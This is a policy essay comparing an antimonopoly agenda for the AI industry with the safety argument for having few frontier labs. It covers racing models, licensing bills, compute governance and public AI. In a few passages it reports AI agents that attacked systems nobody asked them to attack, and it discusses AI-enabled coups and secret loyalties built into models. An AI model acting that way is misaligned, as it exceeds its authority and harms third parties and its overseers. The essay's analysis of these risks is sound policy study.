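# Ganesh Sitaraman's antimonopoly agenda and the safety case for few frontier AI labs

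## What Sitaraman and Narechania propose for the AI industry

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) face the question of whether to favor many frontier developers or few. A frontier developer, or frontier lab, is a company or public body that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Some AI-safety writers prefer few. They argue that a few developers have less reason to race, that is, to cut safety work in order to reach a capability before competitors, and that a government can monitor a few more easily than many. It could do so through licensing, which requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing certain models, or through compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the chips and data centers used to train and run it. Critics of monopoly fear that a handful of firms that control an essential technology will exploit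 their customers and gain political power. Both groups have to account for regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry influences rules or regulators to serve its own interest against the public's.

Two American law professors have set out the antimonopoly side in detail. Ganesh Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research center on political economy and regulation. According to Vanderbilt University, he was previously a senior advisor to Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2020 presidential campaign. Tejas Narechania teaches law at Berkeley and, according to his Equitable Growth page, was special counsel at the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, in 2012 and 2013.

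Narechania and Sitaraman circulated their main article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, as a draft in October 2023, and the *Yale Law & Policy Review* published it the next year. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that a few firms already dominate the parts of the industry on which everyone else depends. They want governments to respond with antimonopoly tools, meaning policies against the economic and political harms of monopoly and oligopoly. These tools include antitrust law, under which public agencies and injured firms sue over mergers and abuses of market power. They would keep antitrust law but use other antimonopoly tools for much of the work.

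### The AI stack and its concentration

Sitaraman and Narechania divide the AI supply chain, or AI stack, into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Their example is a user who asks ChatGPT for a joke. The application, ChatGPT, passes the request to a model, GPT-4. The model runs in Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and Azure runs on chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures.

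Concentration is greatest in chips. Narechania and Sitaraman cite 2023 press estimates that Nvidia held between 80 and 95 percent of the market for AI graphics processors. TSMC held about 58.5 percent of contract chip manufacturing in 2022, against 15.8 percent for Samsung, the only other maker of comparably small and powerful chips. The smallest chips require photolithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, for up to $200 million each. These figures are old, but the ranking had not changed by April 2025, when Sitaraman restated the case in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the Law and Political Economy Project. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have meanwhile designed their own AI chips. Narechania and Sitaraman read this as a tentative move from monopoly toward vertical integration, where one firm owns several layers, and they see problems for competition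 in both.

The article describes cloud computing as an oligopoly of Amazon Web Services (AWS), with more than 30 percent of the market, Microsoft Azure, with close to 20 percent, and Google Cloud, which is further behind. Data centers cost so much that few firms can build them at scale. Customers also find it hard to leave, since they must rework their software and sometimes pay "egress fees" to take their data out. Some businesses have said they would not switch even for a 20 percent discount. The market looked much the same in the third quarter of 2026, when AWS had 26 percent, Microsoft 19 and Google 16, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined share was 61 percent, compared with 62 a year earlier, in a market that had grown by 55 percent. The smaller sellers now include frontier developers. SpaceX, which acquired the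 AI company xAI in 2026, has 3 percent and Anthropic has 2.

The article gives no market shares for models. Sitaraman and Narechania predict that only one or a few foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) will survive for each kind of application, because training is expensive and user feedback favors models already in use. Training takes a great deal of computing power and data, and a model in use can gather new data from its users, improve, and so attract more users. Narechania had argued earlier that machine learning has the traits of a natural monopoly. By 2025 Sitaraman called the model layer "more competitive" than chips and cloud, and named OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic as leaders. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as dominant builders.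 (Asad Ramzanali works at Sitaraman's center; Tom Wheeler is a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission.) A market with three strong rivals is not a monopoly, so the finding of concentration is weaker for models than for chips.

The application layer is the most crowded. New applications appear constantly because building on an existing model costs little compared with training one, although serving millions of users is expensive. But most application companies rent the model, the cloud or both from companies that may also compete with them.

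### Four harms

The first charge against an unregulated AI oligopoly is economic abuse, much of it through self-preferencing. A company that sells both access to a model and applications can charge rival application makers more than its own unit pays, give them newer versions late, or refuse to serve them. Narechania and Sitaraman found related conduct lower in the stack. TSMC put Apple ahead of other customers during chip shortages, and several software firms complained that AWS had copied their products. They found no clear sign of such behavior at ASML. Ramzanali and Wheeler describe a later case, from mid-2025, in which Anthropic cut off the coding tool Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. The case fits the pattern because Anthropic sells a competing tool, Claude Code, though an Anthropic cofounder gave Windsurf's likely owner as the reason, not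 its product.

Relying on one supplier creates risk even when that supplier does nothing wrong. If war or a natural disaster stopped TSMC's factories, military and civilian users would immediately lose their main source of advanced chips. A cyberattack or an employee's mistake at one cloud provider could take down dozens of AI applications, and their owners could not easily restart them elsewhere because cloud platforms are not compatible with one another. A flawed model would do similar damage if every hospital relied on it for the same diagnosis.

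When a few firms collect most of the AI industry's profits, inequality grows because the money goes to a small number of executives, engineers and shareholders, most of them in a few rich countries. This concentration also damages democracy, partly because the wealth buys political influence and partly because the firms control information. If most people get their news and answers through applications built on two or three models, the owners of those models can affect which subjects and views reach the public. Sitaraman and Narechania rely here on political-science research about wealth and lobbying in the United States generally, so applying it to AI companies is an inference.

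Sitaraman and Narechania also argue that some bias and privacy problems that look technical may come from market structure. For example, the seller of a biased facial-recognition product has little reason to fix it if police forces have no other supplier. They do not promise that competition would solve these problems.

### Rules in advance or antitrust suits

Antitrust law could in principle reach much of the economic abuse, and Sitaraman and Narechania object mainly to how it works. An antitrust case starts after the harm, takes years, and binds only the defendant. By the time it ends, customers may be locked in and competitors gone. Private firms could also sue, but an application maker will hesitate to sue a company whose model it depends on.

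The US Supreme Court has also made the relevant claims hard to win. In a predatory-pricing case, where a firm sells below cost to drive out a rival, the plaintiff must show that the defendant could later recoup its losses. In a price squeeze, a firm that controls an input charges its rivals a high wholesale price while selling its own service cheaply. Internet providers accused AT&T of this, but in 2009 the Court rejected their claim because AT&T had no duty to sell to them at wholesale. A cloud company could squeeze an independent model developer in the same way. Under the "essential facilities" doctrine, the owner of something competitors need and cannot duplicate must give them reasonable access, but in 2004 the Court declined either to recognize or to repudiate the doctrine.

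Rules set in advance bind every firm in a layer from the start, and an expert agency can revise them as conditions change. Narechania and Sitaraman answer the objection that AI moves too fast for such rules by arguing that the technology changes quickly but the structure of the industry does not. The cloud figures for 2026 support this claim. The model layer supports it less, since its leading companies have changed and its developers have begun to sell cloud services. Narechania and Sitaraman also reject the idea that regulation must slow innovation. They point to the internet, where rules that kept network owners from favoring their own services helped online businesses grow. They concede in a footnote that advance rules can backfire, for instance by creating new barriers to entry.

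### Why open-source models may not be enough

Sitaraman and Narechania think some scholars and companies overstate how far open-source models, which outsiders can download and adapt, can spread power without much regulation. Some of these models are only partly open. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, requires the company's approval for any product with more than 700 million users. Even a free model has to run on chips in a data center, and the owners of that infrastructure can steer customers to their own products or copy the work of open-source developers, as Amazon did in 2019 when it launched a database service based on the open-source MongoDB. Free release can even strengthen a leading firm. Google gives away its Android operating system and outside developers write applications for it, but Google and Apple remain the two main competitors in phone operating systems.

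This argument is strong for chips and cloud, which no free model can replace, but weaker for models themselves. Early in 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a model that matched or outperformed the leading American models with, as Sitaraman put it, "a fraction of the resources", which counts against the article's expectation that cost would keep newcomers out. Sitaraman instead concluded that competition drives innovation over the long run, so protecting national champions from regulation would be self-defeating. Around the same time, Vice President J.D. Vance criticized "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris, and Sitaraman worried that policymakers would take the two events as a reason to leave America's largest AI companies alone.

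### Four families of tools

Sitaraman and Narechania use "industrial policy" narrowly, to mean public investment that builds up domestic production. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 committed $52.7 billion to American semiconductor programs. They approve of such investment but warn that subsidies for the leading firms may extend those firms' lead. For example, the CHIPS program sought at least two clusters of chip factories but did not require two independent firms to run them. They also want government purchasing to be judged by whether it would add to the leading firms' advantage.

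The law of networks, platforms and utilities (NPU law) is the body of rules, set in advance, for infrastructure industries that tend toward concentration, such as railroads, telephones, electricity and banking. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, explains that lawmakers never used a checklist to decide which businesses belonged. They went by family resemblance: the business supplies a service that many other activities need, and something about it, such as high costs or the value of being on the same network as everyone else, limits competition. The authors take three main rules from this tradition:

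- Structural separation bans a firm from owning businesses in two linked layers.
- A nondiscrimination rule lets the firm own both but obliges it to serve all customers, competitors included, on equal terms. Regulators sometimes add public price lists or set the prices themselves.
- Interoperability rules make it easier to switch or combine suppliers, as when telephone companies had to let customers keep their numbers. For AI this could mean a common software interface across clouds or models.

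Separation, the most drastic of these proposals, would make a cloud company that also owns a model developer give up one business or the other. A railroad that owns a coal mine can haul its own coal first and charge rival mines more until they fail, however good their coal is. The Hepburn Act of 1906 targeted this incentive by barring railroads, with one exception, from carrying commodities from companies in which they held a stake. A cloud company can similarly give its own model developer the scarcest chips and the lowest prices while independent developers wait. A nondiscrimination rule would forbid this, but to enforce it a regulator would have to compare prices, waiting times and service quality. Under separation, the regulator would only need to check who owns what.

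Sitaraman and Narechania still see a use for both rules together, because a cloud company that owns no developer could favor some customers over others. They would leave the chip and cloud layers joined for now, since the two may work better under one owner.

A public option is a good or service that government provides alongside private ones. A public cloud would put pressure on private prices and give researchers affordable computing power. Sitaraman and Narechania warn that the National AI Research Resource, a proposed federal program, could end up renting from the large private cloud companies and entrench them. Sitaraman and Alex Pascal extend the idea to publicly owned models in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024).

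Cooperatives belong to their users, who have no reason to overcharge themselves. Sitaraman and Narechania imagine a research cloud owned jointly by universities, nonprofits and government, or a cooperative in which people earn a stake by contributing data. They only sketch these ideas, which are the least developed of their four families of proposals.

In March 2026 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator included structural separation among reforms for Congress to consider after a possible AI crash. It called this a "Glass-Steagall for AI," after the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, reported in December that Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Seattle Democrat, had proposed such a split, along with federal charters and safety testing. Her framework would also license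 AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

### What the article leaves open

Narechania and Sitaraman write that they "do not aim to address every potential problem with AI" or to offer a comprehensive approach to governing it. They focus on market concentration and decline to rank its harms against others, though they mention in passing that cloud and model companies could screen users for misuse. Their October 2023 policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, listed entry restrictions and licensing among the utility tools, partly for safety reasons, but the 2024 article includes neither among its main remedies.

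Sitaraman and Narechania do not say how many frontier developers there should be. Most of their remedies apply to chips and cloud computing. Those that apply to models mainly govern how a developer treats its customers, and an industry with three developers could comply as well as one with thirty. Separating a cloud company from its model developer would change who owns the developer, but not the number of developers. The remedies could increase that number indirectly, because more independent firms could afford to try to build frontier models if they could rent computing power on fair terms or from a public cloud.

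## The safety case for having few frontier developers

Anyone persuaded by the safety case for few frontier developers would see having more of them as a drawback. The case combines separate arguments about racing, inspection and the supply of chips. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others. Many supporters of licensing have never said they want fewer labs.

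### Racing

If the first developer to reach some powerful capability gains a great deal, and safety work takes time, then each developer has a reason to skimp on safety. That reason is stronger if it expects its rivals to skimp too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this reasoning into a small mathematical model.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not care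 who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have the same safety level *s* and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, it now runs *ε* more risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the probability of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

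When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten. Going from ten developers to five therefore lowers the risk less than going from three to two, and a team with no rivals would have no reason to cut safety at all. Taken literally, the model supports having one or two developers much more strongly than it supports having five instead of ten.

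These percentages depend heavily on the inputs and are not forecasts. Doubling *µ*, which makes skill count for more and recklessness for less, cuts the risk to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five. Halving the enmity has the same effect. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', extra teams can make the race safer. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 6, the risk is about 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom wins in a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that fewer teams are safer in most situations, and they recommend encouraging groups to merge. OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a similar idea. The company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work)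 before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

Several assumptions favor the pessimistic result: teams choose their safety level once, nobody regulates them, and customers do not reward caution. The model also gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, so a disaster hurts them all equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out in its restatement of the model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a model in which the advantage of coming first makes players deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe.

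People inside the labs report similar pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for fewer companies.

Neither does Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he wants developers to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Because of legal obstacles, some of these agreements would need government help. He also thinks competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible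 practice, those companies become much more interested in it. This "Race to the Top" needs several developers, since a monopolist has no rivals to imitate or lose staff to. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic also draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence, and that even the best current safety practice is "woefully inadequate".

Amodei's second essay also supplied a test case. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims match what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted on the forum LessWrong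 in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group considers that figure slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Anthropic has separately committed to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it keeps to this throughout the period of rapid progress, the group expects full automation of AI research to come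 about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

Amodei has also proposed a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, for the whole industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the effect of a 60-day wait. In that model, research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimated delay of about four months is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

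The delay is evidence against the crudest version of the racing argument, because a leading company did slow one part of its work while its rivals stayed close. But it is weak evidence about how many companies there should be. If the delay has a small effect because research continues, a lone developer that paused in the same way would also gain little. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Merging all the American labs would not end the race with China.

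### Inspection and licensing

The second argument is that fewer developers give a government fewer places to inspect and guard, and it would hold even if developers never raced. Inspectors who understand frontier models are scarce, and they must learn about each developer's training methods, staff and data centers. Each developer also stores weights that a thief could copy. Because a thief needs only one copy, an additional developer with poor security can undo the efforts of careful ones.

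Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made part of this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. He expected only a small number of companies to work at the edge of capability and saw a benefit in having fewer to watch, though he also wanted enough of them to give consumers a choice. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing that a single international institution be the only body in the world permitted to develop advanced AI.

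Most licensing proposals from that year did not go nearly so far. At the same hearing, Altman suggested a new agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which became a standard reference for later proposals. The paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licenses. Its reasons were that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and that models spread easily. None of these is a reason to want few developers, and the paper treated regulatory capture as a risk of its own approach. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for licensing sophisticated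 general-purpose models through an independent body. Congress did not enact it.

By December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals before it. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would set up evaluations of advanced models and could block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in when the government steps in and who does the testing.

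| Proposal | Main control | Who tests |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before release | Independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government safety standards and tests before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations |

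Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Of the three, it is the clearest case of licensing, and Hashim and colleagues say its approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. But approval before release comes late if the danger arises inside the company. Amodei's main worry in September was recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to help build the next generation of AI, and a developer can do that with a model it never releases.

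The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of what happens inside the labs. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

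As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three proposals caps the number of developers. A licensing system could in principle approve thirty applicants who meet its standards. Compliance costs might still drive some of them out, and critics suspect that large companies like licensing for this reason, but a senator can support requiring approval before release without endorsing an oligopoly.

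Having only a few labs to inspect helps inspectors little if they cannot see inside them. The small number of frontier developers has also not prevented accidents. Amodei describes a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic.

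Effective oversight seems to depend more on outsiders' access to labs than on the number of labs. Ten labs that admit evaluators would be easier to oversee than three that don't. Amodei has committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The number of developers still affects the cost of oversight, because each would need its own team.

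### Controlling the chips

Compute governance starts from the fact that frontier training needs a great deal of specialized hardware. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare computing power with the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, and find it much easier to govern. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost and send anywhere. Chips are physical objects with four useful properties:

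- Large collections of them are detectable. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of advanced chips, which draw a lot of power and are hard to buy or run unnoticed.
- They are excludable, because a seller or a government can keep them from a particular user.
- They are quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and estimate how many calculations a training run needed.
- Very few companies can make them.

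A government could use these properties to keep a registry of advanced chips and their owners, require cloud companies to check who their large customers are, or set a reporting threshold for training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Lifland prefers capping the computing power that companies use for AI research to blocking models once they reach certain capabilities. Such a cap would apply to every developer, however many there were, and officials could enforce it without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

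All this is easiest when there are few suppliers. If almost every advanced AI chip comes from Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, a handful of companies can keep track of nearly all of them. The United States has relied on this bottleneck since October 2022 to restrict China's access to advanced chips. If there were twenty chip designers, and ten capable manufacturers in ten different countries, many more companies could refuse to cooperate. The safety argument conflicts with the antimonopoly one here, because chips and cloud computing are the layers that Sitaraman and Narechania most want to open to competition.

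The proposed antimonopoly remedies conflict with the safety case less than they first appear to, because they would not produce twenty chip designers soon. A second independent manufacturer in the United States would give American officials one more factory to monitor, on their own territory. Structural separation of clouds from model developers would leave the same few clouds in place. It might also help with monitoring, because a cloud company that owns a model developer has to report on its own subsidiary. A public cloud would add a provider that the government controls.

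Concentrated supply also gives less control than the structure of the supply chain suggests. At hearings in December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of it. A dominant seller is a useful control point only if it knows where its chips go after the sale, or if someone else checks. Better algorithms also weaken chip controls by reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, and developers who follow the leaders often need less.

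Effective compute governance does not require few developers. One tightly controlled chip supplier could serve thirty labs, and a regulator could track all their training runs through their chips. Control would be weaker if three labs led the field but anyone could buy chips from dozens of sellers, because a fourth lab could start up without the regulator noticing. Supporters of compute governance therefore have reason to worry about competition among chip makers, but much less reason to worry about competition among labs.

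### Safety researchers against centralization

Some researchers who take catastrophic risk seriously think concentration is itself one of the catastrophes to avoid. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization studying the transition to advanced AI, examined the extreme case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They were responding to calls for the United States to merge its leading projects into one, probably under government leadership.

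Hadshar and Davidson accept that one project would end racing among Western developers. But China might respond by racing harder, and it is unclear whether a merged project would have a longer lead, since it would pool computing power but lose the motivation of domestic competition. They are just as uncertain about the effect on security. A single project could have fewer sites and stronger government protection, but it would also be a more tempting target, and a government could help several companies protect themselves.

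Hadshar and Davidson find the balance of arguments clearer on power. When several developers compete for customers, each has a reason to offer its best models to the public, and none of them alone has the most capable AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself, and the few people in charge of it would face fewer checks. Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralization mainly for this reason, though they are quite uncertain. They think improving whichever arrangement emerges is more useful than pushing for one project or for many.

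*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how the people in charge might use such power. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, who can refuse. If AI systems could do those people's work, their refusal would no longer matter. A head of state could replace staff with AI that is loyal to one person. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into models that the army or the civil service later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or cyberattack.

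Sitaraman and Narechania also fear for democracy, but they worry about lobbying money and control over information, which work slowly and mostly within the law, while Davidson and colleagues worry about the seizure of a state. The danger from exclusive access grows with the leader's margin over its rivals, so capable competitors offer some protection. They offer much less against secret loyalties, which an insider could plant in a model whether there are ten labs or one. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to adopt rules against AI that helps with coups, have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and give several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems.

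## How the antimonopoly approach deals with safety

In their 2024 article, Narechania and Sitaraman do not directly answer the safety argument for having few frontier labs. When they discuss harmful AI, they mostly mean harmful applications, and they ask how market structure affects bias, error and loss of privacy.

Narechania and Sitaraman think competition or regulation might give companies, such as a facial-recognition seller with no rivals, a reason to fix faulty products. They want such measures to complement direct rules on bias and privacy. Competition helps only if customers notice a defect and suffer from it. A hospital cares if its software makes wrong diagnoses, but the victims of an attack planned with an AI model are not the model's customers, and the attacker would prefer a model with fewer safeguards. The argument therefore has little bearing on the catastrophic risks behind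 the case for few labs.

The article comes closer to compute governance when it discusses bottlenecks. Because all users depend on a few cloud and model providers, a government could make those providers liable for what customers do, which would push them to screen customers. Or it could require every user at the cloud or model layer to have a license, so that only trained people had access. These licenses would apply to users, whereas the bills before Congress mostly concern developers. The article concedes in a footnote that compliance costs might raise barriers to entry. Screening is also in tension with most of the article's remedies, because it works best at a narrow bottleneck and they aim to widen it.

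### A government frontier lab

Sitaraman gave a fuller answer in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, written with Alex Pascal, a former White House official. They use "public AI" to mean publicly owned AI infrastructure and models, combined with utility-style regulation of private firms. They call existential risk from AI remote but not negligible. They argue that safety is a public good in which companies "dramatically" underinvest, and cite a news report of a study that found little research on AI safety. A developer that pays for a new safety technique bears the whole cost, while its rivals and the public get much of the benefit. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to have enough computing power and staff for public employees and independent nonprofit researchers to build and test frontier models.

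They also think public officials should be the first to encounter any dangerously capable system, for reasons of containment, incentives and experience with security. Lockwood disputes all three reasons in *A critique of the call for public AI*. Lockwood has worked on government supercomputers and in the AI infrastructure business, but claims no expertise in AI or policy.

On containment, Sitaraman and Pascal expect the government to work in a closed, classified facility, which they contrast with a more open corporate environment. Lockwood replies that the leading labs are not open and protect their training sites at least as well as the government protects classified data centers. But preventing theft is different from containing a model. The 2026 incidents that Amodei described, in which AI agents attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack, involved companies with strong reasons to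 guard their secrets. A facility with no outside connections would reduce that danger, though a private company could build one too.

Sitaraman and Pascal also expect commercial pressure to make companies release systems without enough testing. Lockwood knows nobody in the industry who plans to release a superintelligence as soon as it exists, and adds that it would be too expensive to offer to everyone. Companies sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic has done with Claude Mythos. But governments also have reasons to hurry. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, and a president who believed a rival was close might press a public lab to deploy early.

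Their last reason is the government's long experience of guarding nuclear weapons, cyberweapons, disease samples and state secrets. Lockwood objects that private firms may not compete in these fields, which would leave no private record to compare with the government's. The government's record is also weakest at protecting files that a thief can copy, which matters most for AI because model weights are such files. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, and attackers used one of them in the worldwide WannaCry attack.

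All three reasons depend on the government building the dangerous system before any private lab does. Sitaraman and Pascal say that public AI would coexist with private AI and not crowd it out, so a private lab could still build it first. To prevent this, the government would have to outpace every company or forbid companies to develop AI beyond a certain point. The paper proposes no such ban. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the accountability that Sitaraman and Pascal value. They expect the president, Congress and the press to hold public developers to account, but a classified facility would exclude the press and most of the independent researchers they hope to help.

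### Staff and contractors

Lockwood thinks hiring is the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood answers that no such people exist in frontier AI. To compete with private labs, the government would have to pay some researchers more than the president earns. Even then, many would dislike slow decisions and a system that makes poor performers hard to remove. A budget dispute in Congress could also leave an expensive data center idle for weeks.

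Sitaraman and Pascal anticipated the complaint that government could not build or hire fast enough, and pointed to the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, the federal effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. They wrote that having to hire many technical experts for public AI would be an advantage, because agencies have outsourced too much. Lockwood answers that the government leads where there is no commercial interest, as with the moon landing, whereas AI is commercially valuable. The examples show that Washington can finance huge projects quickly, but not that it can outbid rich companies for a small group of specialists. Warp Speed also worked largely by paying private manufacturers.

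It therefore supports Lockwood's other main objection, that the paper ignores partnerships that already work. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation fund national supercomputers, but contractors run many of the laboratories, and companies such as IBM and HPE build the machines. Sitaraman and Pascal know of such programs but don't consider them public enough. They worry that a supplier could withhold a critical service, and cite Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine.

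Partnership leaves the government dependent on its partners. But much safety research needs only access to frontier models, and a government could require companies to provide that at far lower cost than training its own. A public lab would be most useful for work that no company would allow, or if companies refused to cooperate.

### Nationalizing the labs

A government could also take over an existing frontier lab. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders proposed this for OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies failed financially, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They note that both companies began as safety-minded alternatives to corporate AI and argue that market incentives then changed them. This weakens Lockwood's earlier claim that such start-ups proved private industry was dealing with safety by itself.

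Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. National laboratories would take over research and product development, under congressional oversight. The data centers would become something like local water or electricity utilities, with regulated charges. Sitaraman and Pascal would add a public developer to the private ones, whereas this plan would convert two private developers. It might also merge their work, since Schneier and Sanders want cooperation to replace "perpetually dueling training runs". This would reduce racing in a way that Sitaraman and Pascal's plan would not.

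Nationalization would give the government an experienced staff on the first day, but it might not keep them for long. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave, which is the outcome Lockwood warns about. If private labs were still hiring, the best researchers could move to them. The plan also depends on a market failure that had not happened by December 2026. The Associated Press reported in November that Anthropic had completed the largest initial public offering ever.

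### What each remedy would do to the number of labs

Neither of Sitaraman's papers works out how its remedies would affect the number of frontier developers, so the likely effects have to be inferred.

Separating cloud companies from model developers would not change the number of frontier labs at first. Google would have to part with either its cloud business or its model developer, and SpaceX, which owns xAI and also sells cloud computing, would face the same choice. Over time the effect could go either way. Independent developers could expect fairer treatment from cloud companies, but a developer that lost a rich parent company would depend on outside investors and might race harder or drop out. Oversight would probably improve, since no cloud company would be reporting on its own subsidiary.

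Equal access to computing power is the remedy most likely to add developers. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider applying it to chip designers and manufacturers as well as clouds, at least while chips are scarce. Suppliers then couldn't serve favored customers ahead of a newcomer, although the newcomer would still need billions of dollars. To enforce the rule, a regulator would have to know who gets how many chips and when, which is also information that compute governance requires. Congress could also give only licensed developers the right to equal access.

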